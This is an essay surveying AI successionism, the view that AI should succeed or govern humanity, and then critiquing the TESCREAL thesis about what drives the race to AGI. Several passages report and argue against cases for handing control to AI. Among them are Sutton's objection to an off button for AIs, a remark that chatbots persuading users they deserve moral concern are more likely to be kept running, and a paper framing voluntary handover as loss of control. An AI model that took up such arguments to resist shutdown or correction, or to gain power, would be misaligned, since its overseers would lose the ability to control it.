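Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give some all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Handover doesn't imply extinction, since someone could support it because they expect humans to live longer and more happily under such a ruler. In late November 2026 Amodei denied that he or Anthropic supports it. Williams thinks one can reasonably infer support from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Even if correct,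 this inference would not make Amodei a successionist in the stronger sense.

### Sutton, Faggella, Page and Musk

The most eminent successionist is probably Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in 2025. That year the *Wall Street Journal* ran an essay on the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", people in AI who are untroubled that machines might push humanity aside. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces long extracts from it. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He thought it would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, but he did not claim that they are.

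Sutton sounded milder in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expects succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans", so he allows that the successors might be people with improved brains. He encourages people to be proud of the succession, and thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done more than anyone to organise successionists. He calls the goal a "Worthy Successor". By this he means, as Torres quotes him, a posthuman mind "so capable and morally valuable" that people would be happy for it to govern in humanity's place and to decide the future of life. He held symposiums on the idea in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025 and at the New York Academy of Sciences that September.

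Samuel attended the New York event on condition that she named only the keynote speakers. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, as were people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella told him he was "probably in the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it was all right if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on because developers had trained the models on human writing. Others wanted to merge with AI, and some did not call themselves successionists. Carson's presence shows that people who attend such a meeting don't necessarily agree with its organiser.

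The views of Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, are known mostly from other people's accounts. In 2015 he argued with Elon Musk about whether digital minds should take over, and called Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark summarized Page's position as the view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Critics often quote these words as Page's own, but they are Tegmark's, so they are good evidence of Page's general position but not of how he would phrase or qualify it.

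Musk may have changed his view. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further function. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this as endorsing the replacement of humans, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called it terrifying. That is a natural reading, though Musk doesn't say in the post what should happen to people once the machines have left.

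Samuel says effective accelerationism also spreads the idea. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, calls it a "meta-religion" that involves "having faith" in the universe's drive towards intelligence, and has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Few statements in the debate are more openly quasi-religious. Her evidence that his admirers share this view is weaker. Marc Andreessen listed accelerationists among his "patron saints", the investor Garry Tan put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and Sam Altman joked to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". All three were expressing enthusiasm for rapid technological progress, which people can have without wanting AI to replace humanity.

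### Succession as the next step of evolution

Sutton gave Patel a four-part argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. The lack of a world government does not always prevent agreement, since in 1987 countries agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to agree on, because far more money and military power depend on AI than on those gases. The claim about power fits relations between humans and other animals, but among humans the cleverest people seldom rule.

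Anyway, the argument yields only a forecast. Every person alive will die, and that gives nobody a reason to hurry it along. To reach the conclusion that people should welcome succession, Sutton needs something more:

1. The universe has passed through great stages, from dust to stars, then planets, then life, and now to minds that other minds design.
2. Each stage is an advance on the one before.
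3. We should welcome an advance even if it ends our own time in charge.

The problem is the word "advance", because a later stage is not automatically a better one. Tapeworms descend from free-living worms that had a gut, which they lost because they can absorb food their host has already digested. Natural selection favoured the change, but few people would call it progress. If Sutton replies that designed minds are better because they are more intelligent or more interesting, then his conclusion depends on that standard and not on evolution.

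Verdon's version appeals to physics. He holds that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder), and he wants to help this along. But a wildfire releases a forest's stored energy far faster than the living forest does, and that is not a good reason to help wildfires spread.

Today's leading AI models also pose a problem for Sutton's account of the present stage. He contrasts replicated things, which we can copy without understanding, with designed things, which we do understand. Developers produce these models by training, can copy them at will, and don't fully understand how they work, so by his own test the models count as replicated things.

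### Could AI be worth more than we are?

At the New York symposium, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he suggested, we should let it, and should not "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". The philosopher Derek Shiller has made a more careful case, in which finite resources matter a great deal. Together their reasoning goes roughly like this:

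1. Experiences are what make the universe valuable, whether a brain or a computer has them.
2. AIs could have much better experiences than humans, and more of them from the same resources.
3. We ought to use resources where they produce the most value.
4. So once such AIs are possible, the resources should go to them, even if humanity dies out.

Samuel objects that value is always value to someone: "And we're valuable to us." This is a good answer to anyone who wants humans to step aside for the sake of the universe, because the universe can't value anything. It works less well against Shiller, whose artificial creatures would value their own lives.

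The premise about resources is easier to attack. Suppose a couple could painlessly kill their son and have two happier children in his place. Hardly anyone thinks the extra happiness would justify it, because the boy is not a replaceable source of happiness, and killing him would wrong him even if total happiness went up. Shiller avoids this objection by proposing that people have artificial children instead of natural ones, so that humanity ends without anybody being killed. His proposal still depends on nearly everyone giving up having natural children, which many people want more than anything else. If some refused, the rest would have to force them or abandon the plan.

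The case for succession also assumes that AI successors would have experiences, but scientists have no accepted test for whether a machine feels anything. If the successors felt nothing, what succession was meant to preserve would be lost, and no one would be left to notice the mistake. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that replacing humanity could destroy things that people don't yet understand, and that it could not be undone. Faggella might answer that a successor without experience wouldn't be worthy. But then no one could act on his proposal until such a test existed, and wanting a worthy successor is no reason to build the ones that companies can build now.

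### AIs as our children

Moravec wrote that he was less alarmed about future machines than many people were, because he saw them as humanity's "mind children". Sutton uses the comparison to argue against control. In the *Wall Street Journal* essay he asked, "When you have a child, would you want a button" that could turn the child off for doing the wrong thing? The argument has only two premises:

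1. Good parents are glad when their children surpass them, and let them take over.
2. AIs are our children, because we made them and they learned from us.

Most people would accept the premise about parents, within limits. Parents don't expect their children to get rid of them, and they would try to stop a son who was planning a massacre, however gifted he was.

The likeness between AIs and human children is also weaker than it seems. Children inherit a body, emotions and a need for other people from their parents, so a mother can guess a great deal about her baby before he can talk. An AI gets its behaviour from training. It can write a convincing letter of sympathy, but we don't know what, if anything, it feels.

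Patel argued that even if AIs count as family, that isn't reason enough to hand them power. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would feel relaxed about handing power to a generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. Parents shouldn't dictate their children's careers, but they do try to teach them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. When Sutton asked whether there are values that everyone can agree on, Patel said he didn't think so, but that people bring up their children anyway. The comparison with children therefore supports something close to alignment, which many successionists reject.

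Sutton then conceded that any such change should be "voluntary rather than imposed". Most people would like their own children and grandchildren to inherit the world, so succession can't go ahead soon unless it is imposed without their consent.

### Is preferring humans like racism?

Page's charge of speciesism uses a word that animal advocates coined in 1970 by analogy with racism.

1. It is wrong to give a being's interests less weight merely because of the group it belongs to.
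2. People who side with humans against digital minds do this merely because of what those minds are made of.
3. So siding with humans is wrong in the way that racism is wrong.

Someone can accept this argument and still reject succession. Opponents of racism want equal treatment, and they don't conclude that one race should make way for another. If conscious AIs existed, the argument would give us reason not to torment them or delete them for fun, but it wouldn't entitle them to the whole planet. Nor can it entitle AIs that nobody has built to anything, because a being that never exists can't be discriminated against.

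The philosopher Bernard Williams went further and defended partiality towards humans. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), he imagined powerful and well-meaning visitors from space who conclude that the world would be better without us. If a human agreed to help them, Williams thought it would be fair to ask which side that person was on. Many readers find this convincing, but a racist could ask a white opponent of segregation the same question, so Williams needs to show that loyalty to humanity differs from loyalty to a race. Partiality towards humans is much easier to defend when it means refusing to help with one's own extermination than when it means, say, paying for a stranger's operation instead of a pet's, and rejecting successionism only requires defending the easier case.

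Samuel's criticism of her fellow humanists is also fair. She thinks they often defend humanity by listing traits that supposedly never change, although people have been changing themselves since farming reshaped their jaws. But people can refuse to be replaced without claiming that human nature is fixed. Similarly, a town's residents can object to having it flooded for a reservoir even if they expect it to look quite different in a hundred years.

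### Two meanings of extinction

Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of all these views, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving any successors. Torres argues that many people who warn about "human extinction" care only about the final kind, and that they stretch the word "humanity" to include whatever posthumans might come after us. Members of the public who agree with these warnings are thinking of themselves and their grandchildren.

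Under the common definitions of existential risk, the replacement of humanity by AI would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition covers events that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and doesn't mention humans. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord refers to humanity's potential, but says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we create.

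Suppose, for illustration, that the best possible future would be worth 100, that unmodified humans could achieve at most 10, and that posthumans could achieve 90. If humans survive forever but never become or build posthumans, at least 90 of the 100 is lost, which looks like an existential catastrophe. If posthumans replace us entirely, only 10 is lost, and the future counts as a success. The definition doesn't assign these numbers, so someone who thinks a future without humans would be worth very little could use it to reach the opposite verdict.

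| Scenario | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Lost potential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Over centuries, everyone's descendants become posthuman | Yes | No | No, if their lives are good |
| An AI that feels nothing kills everyone and spreads through space | Yes | Depends on whether it counts as a successor | Yes, on most views |
| Humans survive but never develop much further | No | No | Yes |
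| Humans and posthumans both flourish | No | No | No |

Torres has identified an ambiguity, and writers on existential risk should say which kind of extinction they mean. But "terminal extinction" is itself a broad term. It includes what palaeontologists call pseudoextinction, in which a species disappears because its descendants have changed so much that scientists give them a new name. This can happen without anyone dying early. Torres uses "pro-extinctionist" both for wanting such a change and for wanting humanity to die out and AIs to take over. Someone might reasonably accept the slow change but strongly oppose the replacement of humanity by AIs.

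In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the newer label lets too many people escape criticism. According to Torres, most adherents of the TESCREAL ideologies reject AI successionism because they want the posthumans to be extensions of themselves, through merging with machines or uploading, but they would still accept the disappearance of our biological species. How much this differs from successionism depends partly on what would happen to people who declined to merge or upload. Torres would be right to see little difference if the posthumans took the land and the sunlight, but if those who declined could live as they liked, it is hard to see who would have been replaced.

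### Yudkowsky, Soares and the word "humanity"

Torres applies this criticism even to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres alleges that they don't care whether our species survives, that they count posthumans as "humanity", and that they hide this from readers of their book.

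Torres has collected quotations from Yudkowsky about replacing or enhancing humans. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." In a conversation with Faggella, he said he "would ultimately make that trade-off" if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to get godlike superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. He has also wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have enhanced ones, and compared an unenhanced child to a severely disabled one, an attitude that disabled critics of transhumanism object to.

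Torres is largely right about Yudkowsky's values, since Yudkowsky doesn't think the biological species matters above everything else. But he insisted to Faggella that the sacrifice is not the choice we face. A person's answer to an extreme hypothetical is also a poor guide to what they are working for. Many people would agree that one may kill an innocent person to save a million, but this doesn't mean they plan to kill anyone. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as seeing the case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without any upgrade to their brains, which would be odd if he wanted those people gone.

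Torres puts great weight on Yudkowsky's musing that one might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and turn the planet into a park. Yudkowsky was discussing future beings who live in computers powered by the Sun, and whether people would be sentimental enough to keep the Earth as it is. He may have meant that people would move out rather than be killed, but it is still a remarkably casual way to talk about removing everyone from their home.

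The charge of concealment is weaker. In 2024 the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares now runs stated in a footnote to a report that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", and that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". Torres contrasts this with the book's reassurance that humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the book might well think that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a permanent ban. The book does contain a hint otherwise, in its line that humanity should not "go extinct and be replaced by something bleak", which leaves open what they would think of a replacement that wasn't bleak.

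Yudkowsky answered this in a 2009 essay, "Value is Fragile", where he argued that a future shaped by minds without detailed human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. He therefore agrees with Faggella that a successor might in principle be good, but thinks the successors we are likely to get would be terrible. He and Torres have similar views on what to do now. Both believe that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and both want the work to stop. Torres wants it to stop for good, believing that nobody could ever keep such a system under control.

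### Kulveit on why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* he mostly asks why people might find it attractive. He starts with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Many people who build AI want to think of themselves as good, yet they are speeding it up despite knowing the arguments that it could be catastrophic. They may also grieve over becoming obsolete, dread extinction, fear being on the wrong side of history, and struggle to reconcile the danger with a lifelong belief that technological progress helps people.

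Ideas that relieve this discomfort will tend to spread, whether or not they are true. Successionism relieves nearly all of it, because it lets people building AI see themselves as heroes, with history on their side and a good future ahead. Kulveit expects people to assemble it from ideas already in circulation: guilt about what humans have done to nature, the struggle against racism, parents' love for their children, and the belief that history has a direction. He sees an older influence in Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which adapts a passage on struggle and aggression by the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, who later helped write the Fascist Manifesto. Chatbots could spread the idea too, since a chatbot persona that persuades users it deserves moral concern is more likely to be kept running.

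Kulveit's account is plausible, and it explains why such views appear in AI companies rather than in unrelated professions, which the philosophical arguments do not. But other beliefs can be explained in a similar way. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can feel that they know an important secret, and can stop worrying about their pension. Kulveit also lists milder ways of easing the same discomfort, such as telling oneself that it is better if the good guys build AI first. A comforting belief can still be true, so his account gives AI builders a reason to check their reasoning, but it doesn't justify the rest of us in dismissing their arguments without examining them.

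He does make one testable claim, that the pressure grows the closer someone is to the work of building advanced AI. To test it, researchers would have to question the same AI company employees when they are hired and again a few years later. Finding more successionists inside these companies than outside wouldn't be enough, because people who already like the idea may apply for those jobs.

Kulveit also warns successionists against moving from the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable to the much bolder claim that whatever happens if we don't intervene will be good. He thinks humans could become far wiser, individually and together, and should do so before making a decision for all their descendants. His position allows that a wiser humanity might choose to hand over to AI, which people who oppose succession on principle will think concedes too much.

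### How many people agree?

People who have listened to AI researchers give different impressions of how common successionism is, and each impression depends on who happened to talk to them. Samuel says it is not a fringe view. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who often hears such talk at dinners and conferences, told the *Wall Street Journal* that believers are few but "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed many AI researchers off the record, and the introduction to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* mentions only "a few" who hope for a world of machines.

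The only figure in this dispute is Teslo's personal estimate, reported by Williams, that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI. The estimate is not based on a sample, and it concerns who should rule, not whether humans should survive.

The public seems to think about extinction differently from successionists. In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published studies of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most thought the difference between the first two was bigger than the difference between the last two. They were thinking mainly of the people who would die, and much less of the future that would be lost. More of them saw extinction as uniquely bad when told that the future would otherwise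 be extraordinarily good. This suggests that an argument from lost potential will not persuade most people unless somebody first describes that potential, though the studies did not measure whether people would accept being replaced.

A survey on whether AI should replace humanity would need very careful wording, because even Yudkowsky, who is trying to stop the technology, would apparently have to say yes if asked whether it could ever be acceptable for better beings to succeed humanity. The questions should separate AI rule from human extinction, a gradual end from a violent one, and successors that certainly have feelings from ones that might not. They should also ask whether people would accept being succeeded by the AI that companies are likely to build in the next ten years.

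### Succession as a loss of control

Most discussions of losing control of AI concern machines that escape or disobey. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, consider the possibility that people give control away. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a person can lose control without anyone else gaining it, either by failing to reach goals or by no longer choosing them.

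No central body sets humanity's goals, which emerge from the arguments, markets and customs of billions of people. Chin and colleagues therefore list ideology among the things that could go wrong. They note that successionist ideas have been gaining momentum, and say that an ideology advocating that humanity give up its goal-setting to AI "may soon gain traction". They acknowledge that some successionists, including Faggella, explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. Their more extreme example, Anthony Levandowski's church Way of the Future, is weak because there is little sign that it ever had a congregation.

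Even if humanity freely chose to hand over to AI, and so got what it wanted, it would still lose control under their definition, which requires that whoever is in control can reset their goals. John Stuart Mill made a similar point about people who sell themselves into slavery. They use their freedom once and can never use it again, so Mill thought that nobody could justify the sale by appealing to freedom. A handover that people could reverse after ten years would be much less troubling, but a superintelligence that had taken charge might not allow them to reverse it.

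Chin and colleagues recommend that humanity change its goals slowly, as it usually has, and check whether the new goals benefit people before going further. They cite United Nations development goals and international treaties as existing ways to do this, and suggest that the notorious slowness of these processes may be an advantage. AI companies are working to a much shorter timetable, and a company can build a successor to humanity without waiting for a United Nations decision.

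## What AI research aims at: the TESCREAL thesis and its critics

Several leading AI companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. This is an odd goal, since most engineers build machines for particular jobs. In April 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in "The TESCREAL Bundle", an article in the journal *First Monday*, that seven overlapping ideologies with roots in eugenics drive the race to AGI. They said researchers should build narrow, testable systems instead.

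The TESCREAL thesis combines a claim about history, a claim about what people believe, and a claim about why companies act as they do. Each needs its own evidence, because movements with a common origin can hold different beliefs, and people who share beliefs may still work mainly for the salary.

### Seven ideologies, one acronym

The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's 2023 conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalled that the two kept having to list the same affiliations after the same people's names. Nick Bostrom, for instance, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, helped found longtermism, and has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists.

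| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits |
| Extropianism | The first organised form of transhumanism, which Max More led in the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | A superhuman AI will come fairly soon and will rapidly improve itself |
| Cosmism | Posthumans should spread through space and re-engineer the universe; the AI researcher Ben Goertzel promotes the modern form |
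| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better; a community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres devised the TESCREAL label for people like Bostrom, so it fits him, but it may not fit the thousands of engineers who work on AGI. According to Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres used the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and their finances, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources are good evidence of what the leaders think and where their ideas came from, but much weaker evidence about ordinary employees, or about what the companies would have done under leaders with different ideas.

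### The line from eugenics

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to change the population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from having them. In the United States this led to forced sterilisation, and California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people. The second wave, in which Gebru and Torres place transhumanism, followed the invention of genetic engineering, which raised the prospect of changing people within a single generation.

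Julian Huxley connects eugenics to transhumanism. The University of Fribourg describes him as both an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism, and quotes his 1962 warning that "our present civilization is becoming dysgenic", meaning that it was damaging humanity's genes. The link is strong for Huxley himself, weaker for the movement that took shape in California decades later, which Oliver Krüger traces to other people, and weakest for effective altruism. The philosopher Peter Singer inspired effective altruists largely through a 1972 essay about famine relief. Torres points out that Singer also argued, in *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), that it can be right to end the lives of some severely disabled newborns. Many disabled people find this view abhorrent, but Singer reached it through utilitarian ethics and could have done so without Huxley's work.

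Transhumanists reply that the old eugenics was evil because it was coercive, and that they want people to choose for themselves. Torres answers that a "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. This prediction about social pressure deserves an answer regardless of what Huxley believed.

The evidence about living people is more serious than the evidence about ancestors. Torres says that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is notorious for his writing on race and IQ. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a message he had sent to the Extropian email list in the 1990s, which said that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Such attitudes matter in people who hope to decide what a better human being would be like, but they don't explain why a company wants to build AGI.

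James Hughes, the sociologist who distinguished thin from thick transhumanism, and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the thesis in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023). Both favour a left-wing futurism, and in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) they discussed the acronym's flaws and possible replacements for "bourgeois futurism". *Cosmos-politanism*, an essay on transhumanist ideas of world order since the First World War, provides some historical support for their position. It finds socialist as well as liberal versions of these ideas, so transhumanism has no fixed politics.

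A socialist past doesn't rule out a eugenic one. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, a communist, wrote to Stalin in 1936 to recommend breeding better people by artificial insemination. The charge of "conspiracy theory" is also too strong, because Gebru and Torres rely mainly on published manifestos and known donations rather than on secret plans. But it is partly fair as a criticism of their habit of treating a shared office or friend as a sign of shared belief.

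Arguments from ancestry also prove too much, since bad or forgotten origins would discredit ideas on both sides. The eugenicist Galton developed correlation and regression, which researchers use to detect racial bias in algorithms. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on an effective altruist forum, traces the critics' own talk of millenarianism to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century.

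### Shared premises and shared beliefs

Torres thinks accelerationists and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky want almost the same future. Both imagine people becoming digital, living indefinitely and colonising space, and they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

Ozy Brennan partly agrees. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (*Asterisk*, 2024), Brennan notes that Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen draw opposite conclusions but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence from Earth should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who hardly mention their shared belief in elections and free speech, though a medieval peasant would notice it at once.

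Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Suppose, for example, that 80% of a community accepted each of the seven ideologies, and that accepting one made a person no more or less likely to accept another. Then only about 21% (0.8⁷) would accept all seven. In reality the beliefs surely correlate to some extent, so the share would be higher, but it could still be far below 80%.

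Gebru and Torres concede that many people working on AGI don't subscribe to these worldviews. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, R. U. Sirius, a veteran writer on transhumanist culture, interviewed Torres and promised to poll readers and other veterans about the TESCREAL bundle. A poll of AI companies' staff would be much more relevant.

Brennan also thinks the quarrel between Torres and longtermists is about facts, and writes that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." In Brennan's view, whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to drive humanity extinct within thirty years.

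That holds for large risks but not for small ones. A 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive now, so nobody has to count future generations to take it seriously. A one-in-a-billion chance means eight expected deaths, and almost any other use of the money would look better. If trillions of possible future people also count, the same tiny chance can outweigh a famine. Brennan replies that hardly anyone in these circles acts on such tiny probabilities, and that philosophers usually treat arguments of this kind as paradoxes to escape. Brennan also says that large effective altruist funders spread their money between present and future people. Gebru remembers someone who had been at an effective altruism conference giving her the tiny-probability argument for working on AI, so the idea did circulate, even if few people acted on it.

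### Why companies pursue general AI

In the early 2010s most AI researchers regarded AGI as fantasy, and people who believed in a singularity were among the few willing to fund it. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wants AGI stopped. But Altman co-founded OpenAI and knew its history firsthand, so his remark is better evidence of influence than a shared vocabulary.

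But the wish for machines with human abilities is much older than the TESCREAL bundle. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Only two of the seven ideologies, transhumanism and cosmism, existed then, and only in early versions. Scientists can also want to build a mind out of the same curiosity that makes them want to understand one.

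Money is another obvious motive. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an introduction to Gebru and Torres's thesis, quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems can attract investors who have no view about posthumans. General systems can also be cheaper. In an invented example, a general model costs $100 million to build and $100,000 to adapt to each task, while a separate narrow system costs $2 million per task. The general model is cheaper overall if it is used for at least 53 tasks. Since about 2020, developers have found that a single large language model can handle translation, programming and many other jobs for which they used to build separate programs.

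The term AGI also helps companies sell their products. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, companies like OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine that would rival human intelligence, and later made it "central to their marketing efforts". A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* goes further, calling AGI a narrative that lets powerful people push the technology they already want. If so, a chief executive's talk of AGI is poor evidence of what they believe.

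Governments have military reasons too. From 1983, the Pentagon's research agency spent about a billion dollars over ten years on machines that could see, speak and reason, including a pilot's assistant and a self-driving vehicle. The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud about nanotechnology and international security.

Chinese companies offer the most useful comparison. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money running a hedge fund, started DeepSeek in 2023 to develop AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective and later described a path to superintelligence. Neither company grew out of the Extropian email list or depends on effective altruist donors. The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan presents the technology as a source of economic growth and national strength.

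These companies show that commercial and national rivalry is enough to keep a race going, but not that the race would have started without the believers, because Chinese companies adopted the goal partly in response to OpenAI's success. China also wasn't completely isolated from these ideas. Hugo de Garis, a cosmist who expected godlike machines, ran an artificial brain laboratory at Xiamen University around 2009, though there is little evidence that he influenced today's companies.

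Gebru's own memories support the view that belief and profit explain different parts of the AI race. More than ten years before the 2023 conversation, she said, people who wanted to save humanity by working on AI were on the fringe, and many researchers laughed at them. By 2023 she could no longer avoid them. Their beliefs had changed little, but the systems had become useful and the investments enormous. The beliefs probably help explain who founded some of the companies and how early, but they explain the size of the race much less well.

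The claim that these ideologies motivate the pursuit of AGI comes in stronger and weaker versions. Jaiswal quotes Gebru and Torres as saying that the ideologies "drive the AGI race". The abstract of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, as posted by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, attributes "much of this goal" to a normative framework with eugenic roots. *Jacobin*'s introduction to Torres's *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (2025) says only that the vision of a digital posthuman future "helps explain" the obsession with AGI. On the available evidence, this weaker claim is about right.

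### The case for narrow systems

Gebru and Torres's practical proposal doesn't depend on the history. They argue that nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do anything, because a test has to specify the task, the users and what counts as failure. A program that looks for tumours in mammograms can be checked against biopsy results, but no single comparison can test a chatbot that may have to plan a diet, draft a will and comfort a teenager.

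There is no agreed standard for AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) examines the social and political values in definitions of AGI. A system that meets OpenAI's economic definition might fail one that requires understanding or the ability to care for someone.

But narrow systems can do great harm. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It had a clear task and plenty of data, but it used patients' predicted costs to estimate their needs. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm gave Black patients lower priority. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The case also supports Gebru and Torres, since the researchers could find the fault only because they could check the algorithm against a defined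 task.

A hospital could get much of the same benefit by limiting what it does with a general model. It could approve the model for summarising discharge letters, test it on a thousand of them, and forbid staff to use it for choosing drugs. These limits would be hard to enforce, because people tend to use a tool for anything it will answer.

### Funding and a close community

Belief can also influence which research questions get funded and which newcomers get hired, even if it doesn't set a company's goal. Gebru complains that effective altruists gave Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of this came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, which invested about $500 million in 2022, before his conviction for fraud. Amazon and Google have since invested far more, for ordinary commercial reasons.

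Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined the wider network in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023). An epistemic community is a group of specialists who share methods, values and a claim to advise policymakers. The term is neutral, and political scientists have also used it for the scientists who helped Mediterranean countries reduce pollution. Ahmed and colleagues argued that the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions reinforce each other. A student might learn about AI safety on a forum, get advice about a career in it, win a prize, and take a job with a funder who read the same forum.

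Such a community can learn quickly, because its members know each other's work and don't have to argue about first principles. But its members can also mistake agreement among friends for independent confirmation. If ten researchers who learned to estimate AI risk from the same few essays all say 20%, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent estimates would be.

Studies of a community like this can show how it selects questions, but not that its answers are wrong. A change in funding would be a better test of how much the money matters. The field lost one of its largest donors in November 2022, when Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed, yet safety papers at the main conferences rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, which gave thousands of researchers a new system to study and makes it hard to isolate the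 effect of the lost funding.

### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe?

Those counts come from a study of the third way belief could shape research, by deciding which harms count as safety problems. In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro argue that AI safety leaves out harm to Black people. They start from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter's claim that the modern West treats the white bourgeois man as though he were all of humanity. Critical posthumanists make a similar complaint. Silva and Oduro conclude that a field with this picture of humanity will call a threat to that man a catastrophe but describe a threat to other people as bias.

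Silva and Oduro look first at companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Most of these concentrate on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, and set no threshold at which racial discrimination would oblige a company to act. The two exceptions they mention are NVIDIA, which sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

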